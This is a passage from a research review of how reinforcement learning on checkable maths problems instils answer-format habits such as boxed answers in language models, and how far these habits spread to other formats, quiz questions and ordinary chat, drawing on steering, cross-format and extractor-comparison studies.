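For example, if a feature for paragraph breaks had an average activity of 0.2 before training and 0.5 after, its drift would be 0.3. Activity was measured at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began to reply.

Most of the change was in roughly ten features, and it was concentrated near the output. The largest drift at layer 27 of the model's 28 layers was more than four times the largest at layer 6. The features that became more active marked the edges of LaTeX blocks, paragraph and step boundaries, the start of new reasoning steps, and arithmetic operators. Those that became less active marked the people, objects and units in the problem, and the connecting text between steps. When Du and colleagues instead looked for features whose activity rose with the reward, they again found mostly features for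 paragraph breaks, new lines and section markers.

This fits the idea that the training mainly changed how the model lays out its work. The labels leave some doubt, though, because Du and colleagues count arithmetic operators as scaffolding, and a solution with more plus and equals signs might also contain more arithmetic. The features for step boundaries and LaTeX edges are better evidence of a change in layout, and they correspond closely to two of the habits that might carry over into ordinary conversation.

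### Adding the features by hand

A feature can become more active without causing anything. To test for a causal effect, Du and colleagues went back to the original model and added the amplified features to its internal activity while it wrote, a technique known as steering:

new activity = old activity + α × (sum of the chosen features' directions)

The number α sets the strength. They tried several values and scored the results in three ways.

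| Model | Share with a marker | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.092 | 0.050 | 0.275 |
| Original, steered with α = 5 | 0.317 | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Original, steered with α = 10 | 0.600 | 0.192 | 0.333 |
| Original, steered with α = 20 | 0.033 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.533 | 0.175 | 0.308 |

At a strength of 10, the steered model behaved much like the trained one. It used a marker in six out of ten responses, and its strict accuracy almost quadrupled. Steering along random directions did not produce the same peak. At a strength of 20, the steered model hardly ever gave a right answer in any form.

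The confidence intervals imply a test of about 120 problems. On that basis, strict accuracy rose from 6 correct answers to 23, which is too large an increase to be chance. Lenient accuracy rose from 33 to 40, which could easily be chance. The features therefore clearly affected whether the model marked its answer, but the test doesn't clearly show that they affected whether it found one. According to the paper's abstract, steering recovers around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning, but in this test the steered model did slightly better than the trained one.

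Steering raises these features on every prompt because the researchers add the same directions each time. Reinforcement learning could have trained the model to raise them only when it recognises a maths problem. The experiment shows that raising a few layout features is enough to produce answer markers, but it doesn't show whether training raises those features when someone asks an ordinary question.

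### Format first, and some reasoning later

The models learn the format early in all of these runs. Xin and colleagues found that for the first 15 steps, a 7B model trained only for format kept pace with one trained for correctness. About 85% of the total improvement came in that period, after which the format-trained model levelled off. In Du and colleagues' run, about 86% of the total amplification of features came in the first 50 of 600 steps.

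A correctness reward can teach the format almost as well as a reward for the format itself. In a separate comparison on MATH-500, Xin and colleagues found the right format in 87.3% of the original 7B model's responses, in 95.0% after training for correctness, and in 96.3% after training for format alone. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own well-formatted responses also reached 95.0%, while fine-tuning on fixed example solutions reached only 88.7% and lowered accuracy. The models apparently learned the format faster from their own well-formatted responses than from the fixed examples.

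But training affects more than layout. Du and colleagues suspected that progress had stalled because their learning rate had fallen towards zero, so they restarted training at a constant rate for 2,000 more steps. Lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408, and the share of responses with a marker rose from 0.108 to 0.983. Strict accuracy was now also 0.408, since almost every answer had its marker. If this test also had 120 problems, the lenient increase amounts to 13 more right answers, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model got better at maths.

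Because models learn the format early, a developer who shortened training to prevent leaks would lose much of the later improvement in reasoning and probably keep the format anyway. Longer training would not necessarily make leaks worse, though, since GRPO stops reinforcing the marker once nearly every response has one.

### Habits that travelled and habits that stayed put

Du and colleagues' markers carried over from one set of maths problems to another. A model they trained on GSM8K gained 13 percentage points in strict accuracy on the harder MATH-500 problems but only 3 points in lenient accuracy, so most of what carried over was the format. The model used a marker in 86% of its GSM8K responses and 36% of its MATH-500 responses.

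That drop is more likely to come from the tests themselves than from their distance from the training data, since a model trained on MATH problems also used markers more often on GSM8K (0.51) than on MATH-500 (0.29). Perhaps longer solutions are more likely to run out of space before the answer.

Two stranger habits did not spread beyond the training problems. After Wang and colleagues trained a model on one problem for well over a thousand steps, it began to surround its correct working on that problem with long passages of unintelligible text in several languages. Its responses to the test problems remained readable and accurate. In one of Du and colleagues' longer runs, the average response to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 as the model learned to give just a tagged answer. It still wrote solutions of normal length for GSM8K and MATH-500 problems outside the training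 set.

These cases show that a model can learn an extreme habit without using it even on other maths problems, let alone in conversation. Boxes and tags may carry over more easily because test prompts often include instructions to use them, or because a final marker suits any maths problem. Wang and colleagues' training problem ended with an instruction to box the answer, and the system prompt for Shao and colleagues' Qwen-Math models also contains one. If such instructions work like inoculation prompts, these runs may understate the risk for a developer whose prompts never mention the format.

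### What changed in a resignation email

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, come closest to testing ordinary chat. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a text predictor with 14 billion weights, on 47,000 maths problems. They trained one copy for 140 steps of GRPO, with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty, and others by supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by a larger Qwen model.

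They then asked the trained models to write an email telling a boss that the user was quitting. They counted a token in a reply as shifted if training had changed its rank among the possible next tokens. The reply from the reinforcement-learning model had 14 shifted tokens, including "formally", "grown", "step" and the angle brackets that the user had asked for around the title. The reply from the fine-tuned model had 158, including "Hmm", "Alternatively" and six instances of "Wait".

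The difference is obvious in the replies. The reinforcement-learning model repeated the request, as instructed, and wrote a conventional resignation letter with no box or "Final Answer". It ended with "Final Answer: 3" when it solved a puzzle about the weights of imaginary creatures, but that prompt had asked for a final answer in that form. The fine-tuned model debated how to follow the email instructions for thousands of tokens and was still doing so when its reply ended. Supervised fine-tuning had brought a habit from maths into an office email. The model had copied the habit from examples and no checker needed it, so this isn't a leak in the sense used here, but someone using the finished chatbot would find it just as irritating.

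One email is weak evidence of how often a format appears. Even if a model boxed 3% of its chat replies, a single reply would have a 97% chance of containing no box. Huan and colleagues also measured the KL divergence from the original model on IFEval, a set of more than 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check. The divergence was 0.019 on IFEval and 0.084 on MATH-500 for the reinforcement-learning model, compared with 0.283 and 0.372 for a model fine-tuned on solutions without a visible thinking stage. Reinforcement learning on maths evidently changed the model's general writing very little.

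An average like this could miss a leak. Suppose training raised the chance of a box at the end of a chat reply from 1% to 4%. The KL divergence at that point would be 0.04 × ln 4 + 0.96 × ln(0.96/0.99), or about 0.026. Averaged over a reply of 200 tokens, this comes to 0.00013, less than a hundredth of the 0.019 that Huan and colleagues measured. Users would soon notice the increase of 3 percentage points, but it would be invisible in the measured average.

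Their measurements of internal activity are also less reassuring than the email. They reduced the activity at each layer to its two main directions and measured how far the centre moved during training. On maths, it moved 8.5 units in the reinforcement-learning model and 19.2 in a model fine-tuned on solutions with a thinking stage. On tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage, it moved almost equally far in both models, by 36.9 and 38.2 units. Such a shift needn't affect the text, but it makes it harder to argue that reinforcement learning on maths leaves the rest of the model alone.

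Most of the models in these experiments are also small and were trained only briefly. Apart from Xin and colleagues' 72B model, the models these teams trained had at most 14 billion weights. Du and colleagues found similar layout features in models with 3 and 7 billion weights, but their causal tests on those models were inconclusive. Shao and colleagues trained for 300 steps and Huan and colleagues for 140, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A larger model might be better at telling a maths problem from a chat message, which would make leaks rarer, or much longer training might make the format more persistent. We can't tell which from these experiments.

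None of these teams counted boxes or answer markers in a large sample of ordinary conversations. Du and colleagues' method would work well for studying the inside of the model on such conversations, since a frozen dictionary can process any text. Running the same 13 copies on a few thousand chat messages would show whether the features for step boundaries and LaTeX edges also rise when there is nothing to calculate.

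## Experiments that train one answer format and then ask for another

A model that boxes its answer when the prompt asks for a box may have a habit of boxing answers, or it may just be following instructions. To tell which, a tester has to ask for a different format. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) did this in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, using models they had trained on boxed answers. In most of their training runs, the models often kept boxing answers when the prompt asked for "####".

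### Two training formats and two requests

Chang and colleagues trained ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion weights, using GRPO for 100 steps on GSM8K problems. They prompted five copies to put the answer in a box, and the checker read only boxes. They prompted the other five to put the answer after "####", and the checker read only that. The copies formed five pairs, and both copies in a pair used the same random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a run.

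They then gave every copy and the starting model 1,319 new GSM8K problems twice, once with each request. They needed the starting model's results to tell whether training had made the copies less likely to follow the "####" request. The starting model supplied a number after "####" in 95.45% of its responses when the prompt asked for one, and a box in 99.77% when the prompt asked for that. These figures include wrong answers and responses that used both formats.

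The table shows how the copies trained on boxes responded to the request for "####". The last column adds the responses that contained only a box to those that contained both formats.

| Model | Supplied a "####" answer | Change (points) | Contained a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95.45% | | 7.1% |
| Seed 83 | 60.12% | −35.33 | 94.1% |
| Seed 84 | 25.63% | −69.83 | 92.3% |
| Seed 85 | 97.95% | +2.50 | 5.6% |
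| Seed 86 | 59.51% | −35.94 | 71.9% |
| Seed 87 | 21.08% | −74.37 | 96.1% |

In the four runs that got worse, nearly every response without a "####" answer had a box instead. With seed 87, for example, 1,041 responses lacked a "####" answer, and 1,038 of them had a box. Responses with a "####" answer often included a box too, though the prompt hadn't asked for one. With seed 83, 718 of the 793 responses with a "####" answer also had a box.

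The interference went in only one direction. Copies trained on "####" still gave a box at least 99.55% of the time when the prompt asked for one. The starting model was already slightly more reliable with boxes, so training on boxes may have strengthened an existing preference, while training on "####" worked against it.

To sum up each pair of copies in one number, Chang and colleagues compute an interaction:

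interaction = ("####"-trained − box-trained, when asked for "####") − ("####"-trained − box-trained, when asked for a box)

For seed 83, the interaction is (99.70 − 60.12) − (99.62 − 99.85), or 39.8 percentage points. Subtracting the second difference removes any advantage that one copy has under both requests, which it might have because it finishes its responses more often. The interaction averaged 47.08 points over the five seeds and ranged from 1.97 to 78.70.

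The same formula, applied to accuracy, gives an average interaction of 42.70 points with strict scoring and −0.20 with Math-Verify, Hugging Face's more tolerant checker. On these problems, the copies trained on boxes gave about as many right answers as the others, but often put them in places that strict scoring doesn't count.

### Why the usual test misses it

With seed 87, training on boxes raised the share of responses with a box from 7.1% to 96.1% when the prompt asked for "####". When the prompt asked for a box, the starting model and the trained copy both supplied one in 99.77% of responses. A developer who tested the model only in its training format would have missed this change, and could not have told seed 87 from seed 85, which still followed the request for "####".

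This is more interference than we would expect from the arithmetic of GRPO, since the starting model already boxed nearly all its answers when the prompt asked for a box. The ratio k, which is the change under a new prompt divided by the change under the training prompt, is undefined here because the denominator is zero.

The most likely explanation is that every training prompt asked for a box, so the training never distinguished between boxing answers on request and always boxing them. The five runs ended up at very different points between these two rules, as one might expect if the reward favoured neither, but this doesn't explain why four of the five moved towards boxing. A KL penalty, which Chang and colleagues didn't use, might have helped here because the test prompts were so similar to the training prompts.

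Asking for the format during training therefore did not keep it out of other maths answers. This is consistent with research on inoculation prompts, which found that prompts resembling the training prompt can bring a suppressed habit back, since the two requests in Chang and colleagues' main test were single sentences that differed only in their last few words.

They also tried two paraphrases of the instruction on 300 of the problems, including "Think through the problem step by step. Give the final answer after '####'." The share of responses that supplied the "####" answer fell by an average of 41.5 points with the original wording, and by 34.3 and 41.1 points with the paraphrases. With all three wordings, the same four seeds got worse and seed 85 improved. The failure therefore doesn't depend on one exact sentence, but every test used a GSM8K problem.

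### Changing only the marker

Chang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to check that models can learn such a preference from the marker alone. They prepared two sets of 7,377 worked solutions that were identical except for the final marker, which was a box in one set and "####" in the other. The training prompts contained only the question, with no instruction about format.

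Preference here is the model's strict score when asked for "####" minus its strict score when asked for a box. The starting model did far better with boxes, so its preference was −55.90 points. It was +53.52 after fine-tuning on the "####" solutions and −55.40 after fine-tuning on the boxed ones. These are averages over three seeds, which hardly differed.

Both fine-tuned models almost never used the other format when instructed to. With every seed, the model that had copied "####" scored 0% under strict scoring when told to box its answer, although more than half of its answers were correct under lenient scoring. Lenient accuracy had also dropped from about 70% to 55% in both models, so the fine-tuning had made them worse at arithmetic. Training on prompts without a format instruction may have strengthened the habit, as the inoculation research would predict. But this experiment also used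 a smaller model and a different training method, so we can't tell from it how much the missing instruction contributed.

### Dropping the marker from the reward

Chang and colleagues next changed what the checker required during reinforcement learning. Before training, the 1.5B model got 11.1% on GSM8K with strict scoring, which requires the "####" marker, and 70.7% with lenient scoring, because it usually solved the problem but left out the marker. The strict score rose by an average of 62.68 points over three seeds when the reward required the marker, and by 7.33 points when the reward depended only on the answer. Without the marker requirement, individual results ranged from a loss of 10.41 points to a gain of 21.93, so that average is rough, but the difference is still large.

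This supports the earlier argument that a checker puts little pressure on the format if it reads any clear answer. It doesn't directly show that such a checker would have prevented the disobedience in the 7B model, because the 1.5B model hardly used "####" to begin with. A comparison using SmolLM2, another small chat model, is closer to a direct test. The interaction between training format and request was 64.14 points when the reward required the marker and −6.52 when it didn't. But the comparison used a single seed, and the starting model obeyed the two requests only 29% and 17% of the time.

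Chang and colleagues also had two annotators from outside the project read 625 responses from models before and after training on "####". The annotators recorded each response's final answer before seeing the answer key, and a third person reviewed their disagreements. For the 1.5B model, the strict score had risen by 64.29 points, but the annotators' judgements imply that the share of right answers rose by only 2.13 to 4.84 points, a range that reflects responses whose status remained unclear. With sampling error included, the true change could be anywhere from a loss of 27 points to a gain of 30, so the labels can't show whether the model improved. They do show that the strict score rose by more than the share of right answers did. The annotators did not label responses from the 7B models trained on boxes.

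### The right answer in the box and the wrong one after the hashes

A model can also use the requested format but put the wrong answer in it. Chang and colleagues gave MATH-500 problems to the seed 83 copy trained on "####", again asking for "####". It gave an answer in that format in 99.4% of its responses, compared with 63.4% before training. But in 67 of the 500 responses, it put the right value in a box and a wrong one after "####". The starting model had done this three times. In one case, the trained model calculated a sum as −50, boxed it, and then wrote "#### 50". In another, it boxed the complex number 6 + 9i and wrote "#### 69".

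The training data probably explain this. GSM8K answers are nearly all plain whole numbers, so the model may have learned to write a string of digits after "####". On the 180 MATH-500 problems with other kinds of answers, such as fractions, negative numbers or expressions, the trained model wrote only digits after "####" in 159 cases, compared with 3 before training. Correct answers after "####" fell from 87 to 13.

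This is worse than a missing marker for anyone who reads only the marked answer, because the response appears to follow the instruction. It also means that other features of the training answers can appear along with the format. For example, a boxed answer in a conversation might be shorter or simpler than the question requires because the training answers were short or simple.

### JSON and XML

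Some pairs of formats don't interfere with each other. Chang and colleagues repeated the crossed experiment with OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, using JSON and XML, two common ways of structuring data for computers. Before training, the model used JSON in 97.42% of responses when asked for it, and XML in 98.41%. After training on one of the two formats, it obeyed requests for the other slightly more often than before. The interactions for the three seeds were 0.38, 0.30 and 0.68 points.

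Chang and colleagues suggest that interference is less likely when the model already handles the format well. That may be right, but Qwen's starting rate of 95.45% for "####" was not much lower than OLMo's rates, and training cut it to as little as 21%. However, Qwen's starting rate was only 87% and 84% with the two paraphrases, so it handled the format less reliably than 95.45% implies. The model, the formats and the starting rates all differ between the two experiments, and any of these could explain the different results. Training Qwen on JSON and XML, or OLMo on boxes and "####", would help separate these causes.

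### Broader tests of following instructions

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether training models to reason makes them worse at following instructions in general. Its test, MathIF, adds extra instructions to 420 maths problems. A prompt might require lowercase letters, forbid commas, or tell the model to finish with the phrase "Any other questions?" A program checks whether the response follows all its instructions, regardless of whether the answer is right. The best of the 23 reasoning models tested, Qwen3-14B, followed every instruction on 50.71% of the problems.

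To test the effect of training, Fu and colleagues trained four Qwen models with GRPO on about 40,000 maths problems. They used one reward for correct answers and another that added 0.1 for including the tags around the reasoning. The table shows the percentage of MathIF problems on which each model followed every instruction.

| Starting model | Before | Reward for correctness | With tag reward added |
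|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00 | 9.52 | 10.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95 | 10.48 | 14.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28 | 8.33 | 7.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76 | 7.85 | 7.86 |

Fu and colleagues describe the decline as slight but consistent. With the correctness reward, however, three of the four declines are between two and eight problems out of 420, which could easily be chance. Only the general 7B model declined much, from 67 problems to 44, and adding the tag reward removed most of that decline. The starting models also followed the instructions so rarely that their scores had little room to fall. In most cases, supervised fine-tuning on another model's long solutions lowered scores at least as much, and it took the general 7B model down to 33 problems.

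Models may fail partly because they lose track of the instruction while they reason. When Fu and colleagues repeated the instruction at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, although its accuracy on the maths fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. Chang and colleagues' experiment shows a different problem. Their GSM8K responses were limited to 640 tokens, which left little room to lose track of the instruction, and the models that disobeyed nearly always used the format from their training.

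*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests models on instructions that go against what they usually learn in training. Its 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, ask for things such as deliberate typing errors, code without comments, or wrong answers. A language model judges the replies. In the most relevant set, the user rules out the usual layout. One prompt asks for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique, with no numbered list, bullet points or separate paragraphs. This is much closer to ordinary conversation than a maths problem is, but it tests the habit of making lists rather than marking answers.

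On the English questions in this set, GPT-5 scored 72.73%, Claude 4 Opus 47.47% and DeepSeek-R1 29.29%. There are only 41 such questions, so small differences mean little. But models that reason before replying did much better than closely related models that don't. The thinking version of the largest Qwen3 model scored 57.91%, compared with 21.72% for the version that answers directly.

This seems to conflict with MathIF's results, where models that reasoned for longer followed instructions less well. Perhaps reasoning about a hard maths problem distracts the model from the instruction, while reasoning about an easy question with an odd instruction lets it plan the layout. Zhang and colleagues attribute the persistent habits to supervised fine-tuning, but they compared finished models and didn't train any to test this. Thinking models typically get more reasoning training, so the results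 still make it hard to argue that such training always makes models worse at following instructions.

Later models do somewhat better on the test overall, but not consistently. OpenAI's o3, the best model in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, scored about 76% in both languages. *Seed2.0*, a page from ByteDance Seed, whose researchers led the work on the test, lists 80.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, 79.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 78.9% for the company's own Seed2.0 Pro. It lists 72.3% for GPT-5.2, slightly below both of GPT-5's scores in the original comparison. The page doesn't break the scores down by type of instruction, so the improvement may not extend to formatting.

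Training in following instructions can also help reasoning models. *ImpRIF* (2026) reports substantial gains on five tests of instruction following for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, which had complied on only 22.14% of the MathIF problems. *LsrIF* (2026) raised Qwen3-8B's score to 90.2 on IFEval, the set of checkable instructions that Huan and colleagues used. Instructions about the reasoning itself remained difficult in *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), where extra training raised the score of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B only from 0.11 to 0.27 out of 1.

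### From a maths problem to a conversation

The boxes in Chang and colleagues' experiment have two of the features of a leak. The prompt hadn't asked for them, and in four of the five runs they were at least ten times as common after training. But they appeared in answers to the same kind of problem the models had trained on, with a similar request at the end. The researchers also didn't test ordinary conversations.

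The models in this experiment boxed their answers even when explicitly told to put them after "####", and most chat messages contain no conflicting instruction. It would not be surprising, then, if one of these models boxed its answer to a plain request for 15% of 84. But the "####" instruction also implied that there was a final answer to mark. A box should be much less likely in reply to a message about a difficult flatmate, which implies no such thing and may not lead to an answer short enough to box. The experiment therefore gives good reason to expect unrequested boxes in everyday arithmetic and science homework, some reason to expect them in replies with one short answer, such as a boiling time, and very little reason to expect them in advice.

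We can't infer from Chang and colleagues' experiment how often these answer formats will appear in a finished chatbot. They trained a 7B model on a single dataset and tested it right after, while a company may train on many kinds of task and then on conversations. The differences between seeds make prediction even harder. A company that does one large training run might get a model like seed 85 or one like seed 87, and it couldn't tell which from its usual maths scores.

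The results apply more directly to people who ask for a particular format. A pupil who asks for answers in plain words, or a programmer whose software looks for a number after a certain marker, may get a boxed answer anyway. The software might then treat a correct answer as missing.

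## Released models compared with the models they were trained from

Chang and colleagues trained their own models and tested them on maths problems. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Zongye Lyu of Monash University compared models that other groups had trained on checkable maths and released with the base models they came from. Lyu gave both the same questions, mainly multiple-choice ones on science and general knowledge. Lyu wanted to find out how much of the trained models' improvement was only a change in where they wrote their answers, but the results also show how often the models used boxes outside maths.

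Lyu used only pairs in which reinforcement learning with a checker started directly from a public base model. There was no supervised fine-tuning in between, so the differences can't come from worked examples the model copied. Twelve other released models did not meet this condition.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues trained most of the models in the study for *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025). They trained each model with GRPO on about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, and deliberately left out a format reward. When they gave a reward of −1 to responses that ignored the required format, a Llama model wrote longer and longer responses without solving more problems, and its training collapsed.

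### The same replies under different extractors

One question from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, offers four possible speeds for a runner called Anna. Qwen2.5-7B, the base model, ended its reply with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained model ended with "Anna's average speed is `\boxed{B}`." Both answers are right, but an extractor that reads only boxed answers gives a point only to the trained model.

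Lyu measured this effect by scoring every reply twice, first with an extractor from public evaluation or training code and then with a more tolerant one written for the study. The tolerant extractor accepts a letter in a box, after "the answer is" or "Answer:", on a line by itself, or after "option" or "choice". If it finds no letter in any of these places, the reply counts as wrong. The two scorings give three quantities:

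reported gain = trained model's accuracy − base model's accuracy, with the public extractor

fixed-extractor gain = trained model's accuracy − base model's accuracy, with the tolerant extractor

format share = (reported gain − fixed-extractor gain) / reported gain

On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the trained model's gain was 30.6 points with the box-only extractor and 9.8 points with the tolerant one. The 20.8-point difference arose only because the trained model put its answer in a box more often, so the format share of the larger gain is 20.8/30.6, or 68%. Other public extractors gave very different results on the same replies.

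| What the extractor looks for | Gain from training (points) |
|---|---|
| The last box (two public extractors) | +30.6 |
| A box or a clearly stated letter (the tolerant extractor) | +9.8 |
| A box first, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| "Answer:" followed by a letter | −1.8 |

Even 9.8 points is probably too high. The tolerant extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's replies, compared with 7 of the trained model's, but 43 of those 56 contained the right answer. In 27 of the 43, the base model had written "boxed{B}" without the backslash, apparently a slightly wrong version of the box command the prompt called for.

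### How much of the gain was format

Lyu repeated this calculation on ARC-Challenge and on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two broad tests of knowledge. Four pairs of models with 7 billion weights showed a clear gain that the tolerant extractor could also measure. Their average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the tolerant one, so the format share was 82%, with a 95% interval of 77.4% to 87.2%. Three pairs of Qwen models accounted for 98.5% of the total reported gain, so this is a finding about Qwen models trained by one research group.

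Since the result depends on an extractor written for the study, Lyu also had two Claude models read 2,720 of the replies, with a third to settle disagreements. These readers saw the question and the reply, but not the answer key or which model had written the reply. Where the tolerant extractor had found a letter, the readers found the same one 98.6% of the time. They also found answers in about a tenth of the replies where the extractor had found none, and these answers were correct more often for the trained models. The format share was 77% with their readings, but the sample is too small to show whether this really differs from 82%.

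The share stayed between 75% and 87% when Lyu changed the rules for including results or left out one pair or one test at a time. It varied more with the choice of public extractor, from about 85% for the two that read only boxes to 56% for the one that also reads letters in the text. In an early trial with a different system message, one pair's share on MMLU was 31%, compared with 88% and 86% for the two prompts in the main study.

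These percentages don't show how much of any published improvement came from format. Zeng and colleagues report that training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MMLU score from 38.0% to 56.6%, but they used their own prompt and a script based on the extractor that also reads letters. Lyu did not reproduce that evaluation.

### Boxes on quiz questions

The format share is a poor measure of how far a habit has spread because it depends on which answers an extractor misses. Across 20 combinations of model, test and prompt, it had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the increase in boxing. The boxing rates are more informative, and the table gives them as the share of readable answers to these multiple-choice questions that included a box.

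| Replies counted | Base models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Six pairs, both prompts | 26.6% | 58.3% |
| Same pairs, where neither model ran out of space | 34.7% | 81.9% |
| The four pairs behind the 82%, both prompts | 29.5% | 66.9% |
| Six pairs, prompt asking for a box | 45.4% | 69.5% |

In both the base models and the trained ones, 96% to 97% of readable answers to maths problems from GSM8K and MATH-500 had a box, which left little room for an increase. On quiz questions, boxes were more than twice as common in the trained models. As in Chang and colleagues' experiment, the usual maths tests would not show this change.

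Half of the quiz prompts asked for a box, so these averages include boxes that the models were told to write. With the plain prompt, which did not request a format, the trained models in the four pairs still used a box in 54.8% of their replies. From the six-pair figures, we estimate that training raised the boxing rate with the plain prompt from roughly 8% to roughly 47%, assuming both prompts produced about equally many readable answers.

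The Qwen2.5-Math models, however, come with a default system message that requests the final answer in a box, and Lyu left it in place. Two of the four pairs therefore received the request even under the plain prompt. This also affects the 86% format share under that prompt.

The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B gives cleaner evidence, because its system message doesn't mention boxes. On MMLU with the plain prompt, training raised its measured accuracy by 44.8 points when answers were scored with a box-only extractor. The trained model must therefore have put a correct answer in a box in at least 44.8% of its replies, without being asked. With the tolerant extractor, the gain was only 3.0 points, so the base model could also give most of these answers.

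Other models did not do this. The next table combines Lyu's box-only results on MMLU with Zeng and colleagues' description of the training prompts. Some models were trained on prompts that asked for a box, and others only on prompts that said "Let's think step by step."

| Model | Training prompt asked for a box | Gain when the test prompt asks for a box | Gain with the plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
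| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | +28.4 | +44.8 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Yes | +40.4 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Yes | +2.6 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | No | −2.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | +1.6 | 0.0 |

A gain of exactly 0.0 most likely means that neither the base model nor the trained one put its answers in a box. If so, Mistral-Small-24B learned to box quiz answers only when asked, as we would expect from research on inoculation prompts, since it was trained with that request. Qwen2.5-7B was trained with the same kind of request but boxed its answers even when not asked.

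Training can also move answers away from the usual places. In a 100-question trial using the step-by-step prompt, Lyu compared a Llama model before and after training. The tolerant extractor could read 90% of the base model's ARC-Challenge answers and 68% of the trained model's. On MMLU, the figure fell from 70% to 38%. Neither model put its answers in a readable box, even when the prompt asked for one.

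### A larger model that rarely boxed its answers

The strongest counter-example is the model that Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained in *DAPO*. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion weights, and trained it on 17,000 maths problems with a variant of GRPO. The reward depended on whether the answer was right, with a penalty for overlong responses, and there was no KL penalty. They rewrote the problems so that every answer was a whole number, which a program can check more reliably. If an answer had been 11 − 2√6, for example, the new version asked for 11 + 2 + 6, or 19.

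Lyu found a format share of 2.1% for this pair, with an interval of −18.5% to 19.9%. The reported gains across nine comparisons totalled 94.0 points, and all but 2.0 of those points remained with the tolerant extractor. Training on maths made this model better at answering quiz questions, and almost none of the reported improvement depended on where it wrote its answers.

When prompted to use a box, the 32B base model did so in 99.2% of its replies, so training could hardly raise that rate. The base models in the four smaller pairs did so in 42.2%. With the plain prompt, the trained 32B model used a box in only 14.8% of its replies, compared with 54.8% for the smaller trained models.

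But 14.8% is still about 13 times the base model's rate of 1.1%. The format share doesn't show this increase because it depends on the difference between two gains that happened to be about the same size. With the plain prompt, a box-only extractor could read almost none of the base model's answers and 12% to 19% of the trained model's. The resulting gains of 9.8 to 12.2 points came entirely from a few newly boxed answers. The tolerant extractor could read most answers from both models, and it showed genuine gains of 10.4 to 12.8 points. So this model did pick up a habit of boxing, but a much weaker one than Qwen2.5-7B did.

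### Size, recipe or starting point

Before running the test, Lyu said that a format share below 40% for the 32B pair would limit the main result to models with 7 billion weights or fewer. This limit is sensible, but the 32B pair differs from the smaller pairs in training recipe and base model as well as size, and a single pair can't show which of these differences matters.

The recipe is a good candidate, because the model apparently trained with a different answer marker. The blog post *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the instruction that comes with the DAPO problems, which tells the model to end with a line that begins "Answer:". A model trained to write "Answer: 19" would have been unlikely to start boxing its quiz answers.

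If that were the whole explanation, we might expect "Answer:" to have spread to the quiz questions instead. One of the public extractors looks for this marker followed by a letter, and it showed no clear gain for the 32B pair on any test. It probably would have if the trained model had begun writing "Answer: B" much more often than the base model. The model may have written the marker in a form this extractor doesn't match, such as "Answer: 5 m/s". Still, the lack of a clear gain is some evidence that the habit stayed with the maths problems, which makes the counter-example stronger than it would be with the low boxing rate alone.

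Size may matter because larger models are often better at following format instructions. The 32B base model already used the format the prompt asked for, so few of its answers were in places an extractor would miss. But Mistral-Small-24B, also a large model, gained 40.4 points on MMLU from training when the prompt asked for a box and the extractor read only the box. That was more than any of the smaller models in the earlier table gained. The model's format share is too uncertain to use because only three of its comparisons met the study's conditions.

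Existing models may allow a direct comparison, because Zeng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B, the DAPO model's base model, using prompts that asked for a box. If, under a plain prompt, their version boxes its quiz answers far more often than the DAPO model does, the training recipe is probably the cause. If it boxes them just as rarely, size or the base model is the better explanation, and training Qwen2.5-7B with the DAPO recipe could help decide between them.

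### Models that boxed their answers already

A model can also strongly tend to box its answers before further training. Sang and colleagues noticed this when they tested four Qwen3 models with the DAPO instruction. The models' MATH-500 scores were far below those published in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), with the smallest model scoring 39.1% compared with the published 84.8%.

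To find out why, Sang and colleagues gave the models the same problems with an instruction to box the answer, with the DAPO instruction, and with no instruction, and took 16 responses to each problem. The checker read only "Answer:" lines for the DAPO instruction and only boxes in the other two conditions. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500.

| Model | Asked for a box | No instruction | Asked for "Answer:" |
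|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 81.0% | 78.9% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 78.7% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% | 82.3% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 80.8% | 52.8% |

In the middle column, a response scored only if it contained a correct answer in a box. Each model must therefore have given one at least 78% of the time without an instruction. Adding the request for a box raised the scores by at most 2.1 points.

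The models sometimes used their preferred boxed format even when the prompt specified another. Across MATH-500 and two years of the AIME competition, 18.1% of Qwen3-4B's responses to the DAPO instruction had the right answer in a box that the checker did not parse. The share fell steadily with model size, to 2.7% for the 32B model, which is consistent with larger models being better at using an unfamiliar format.

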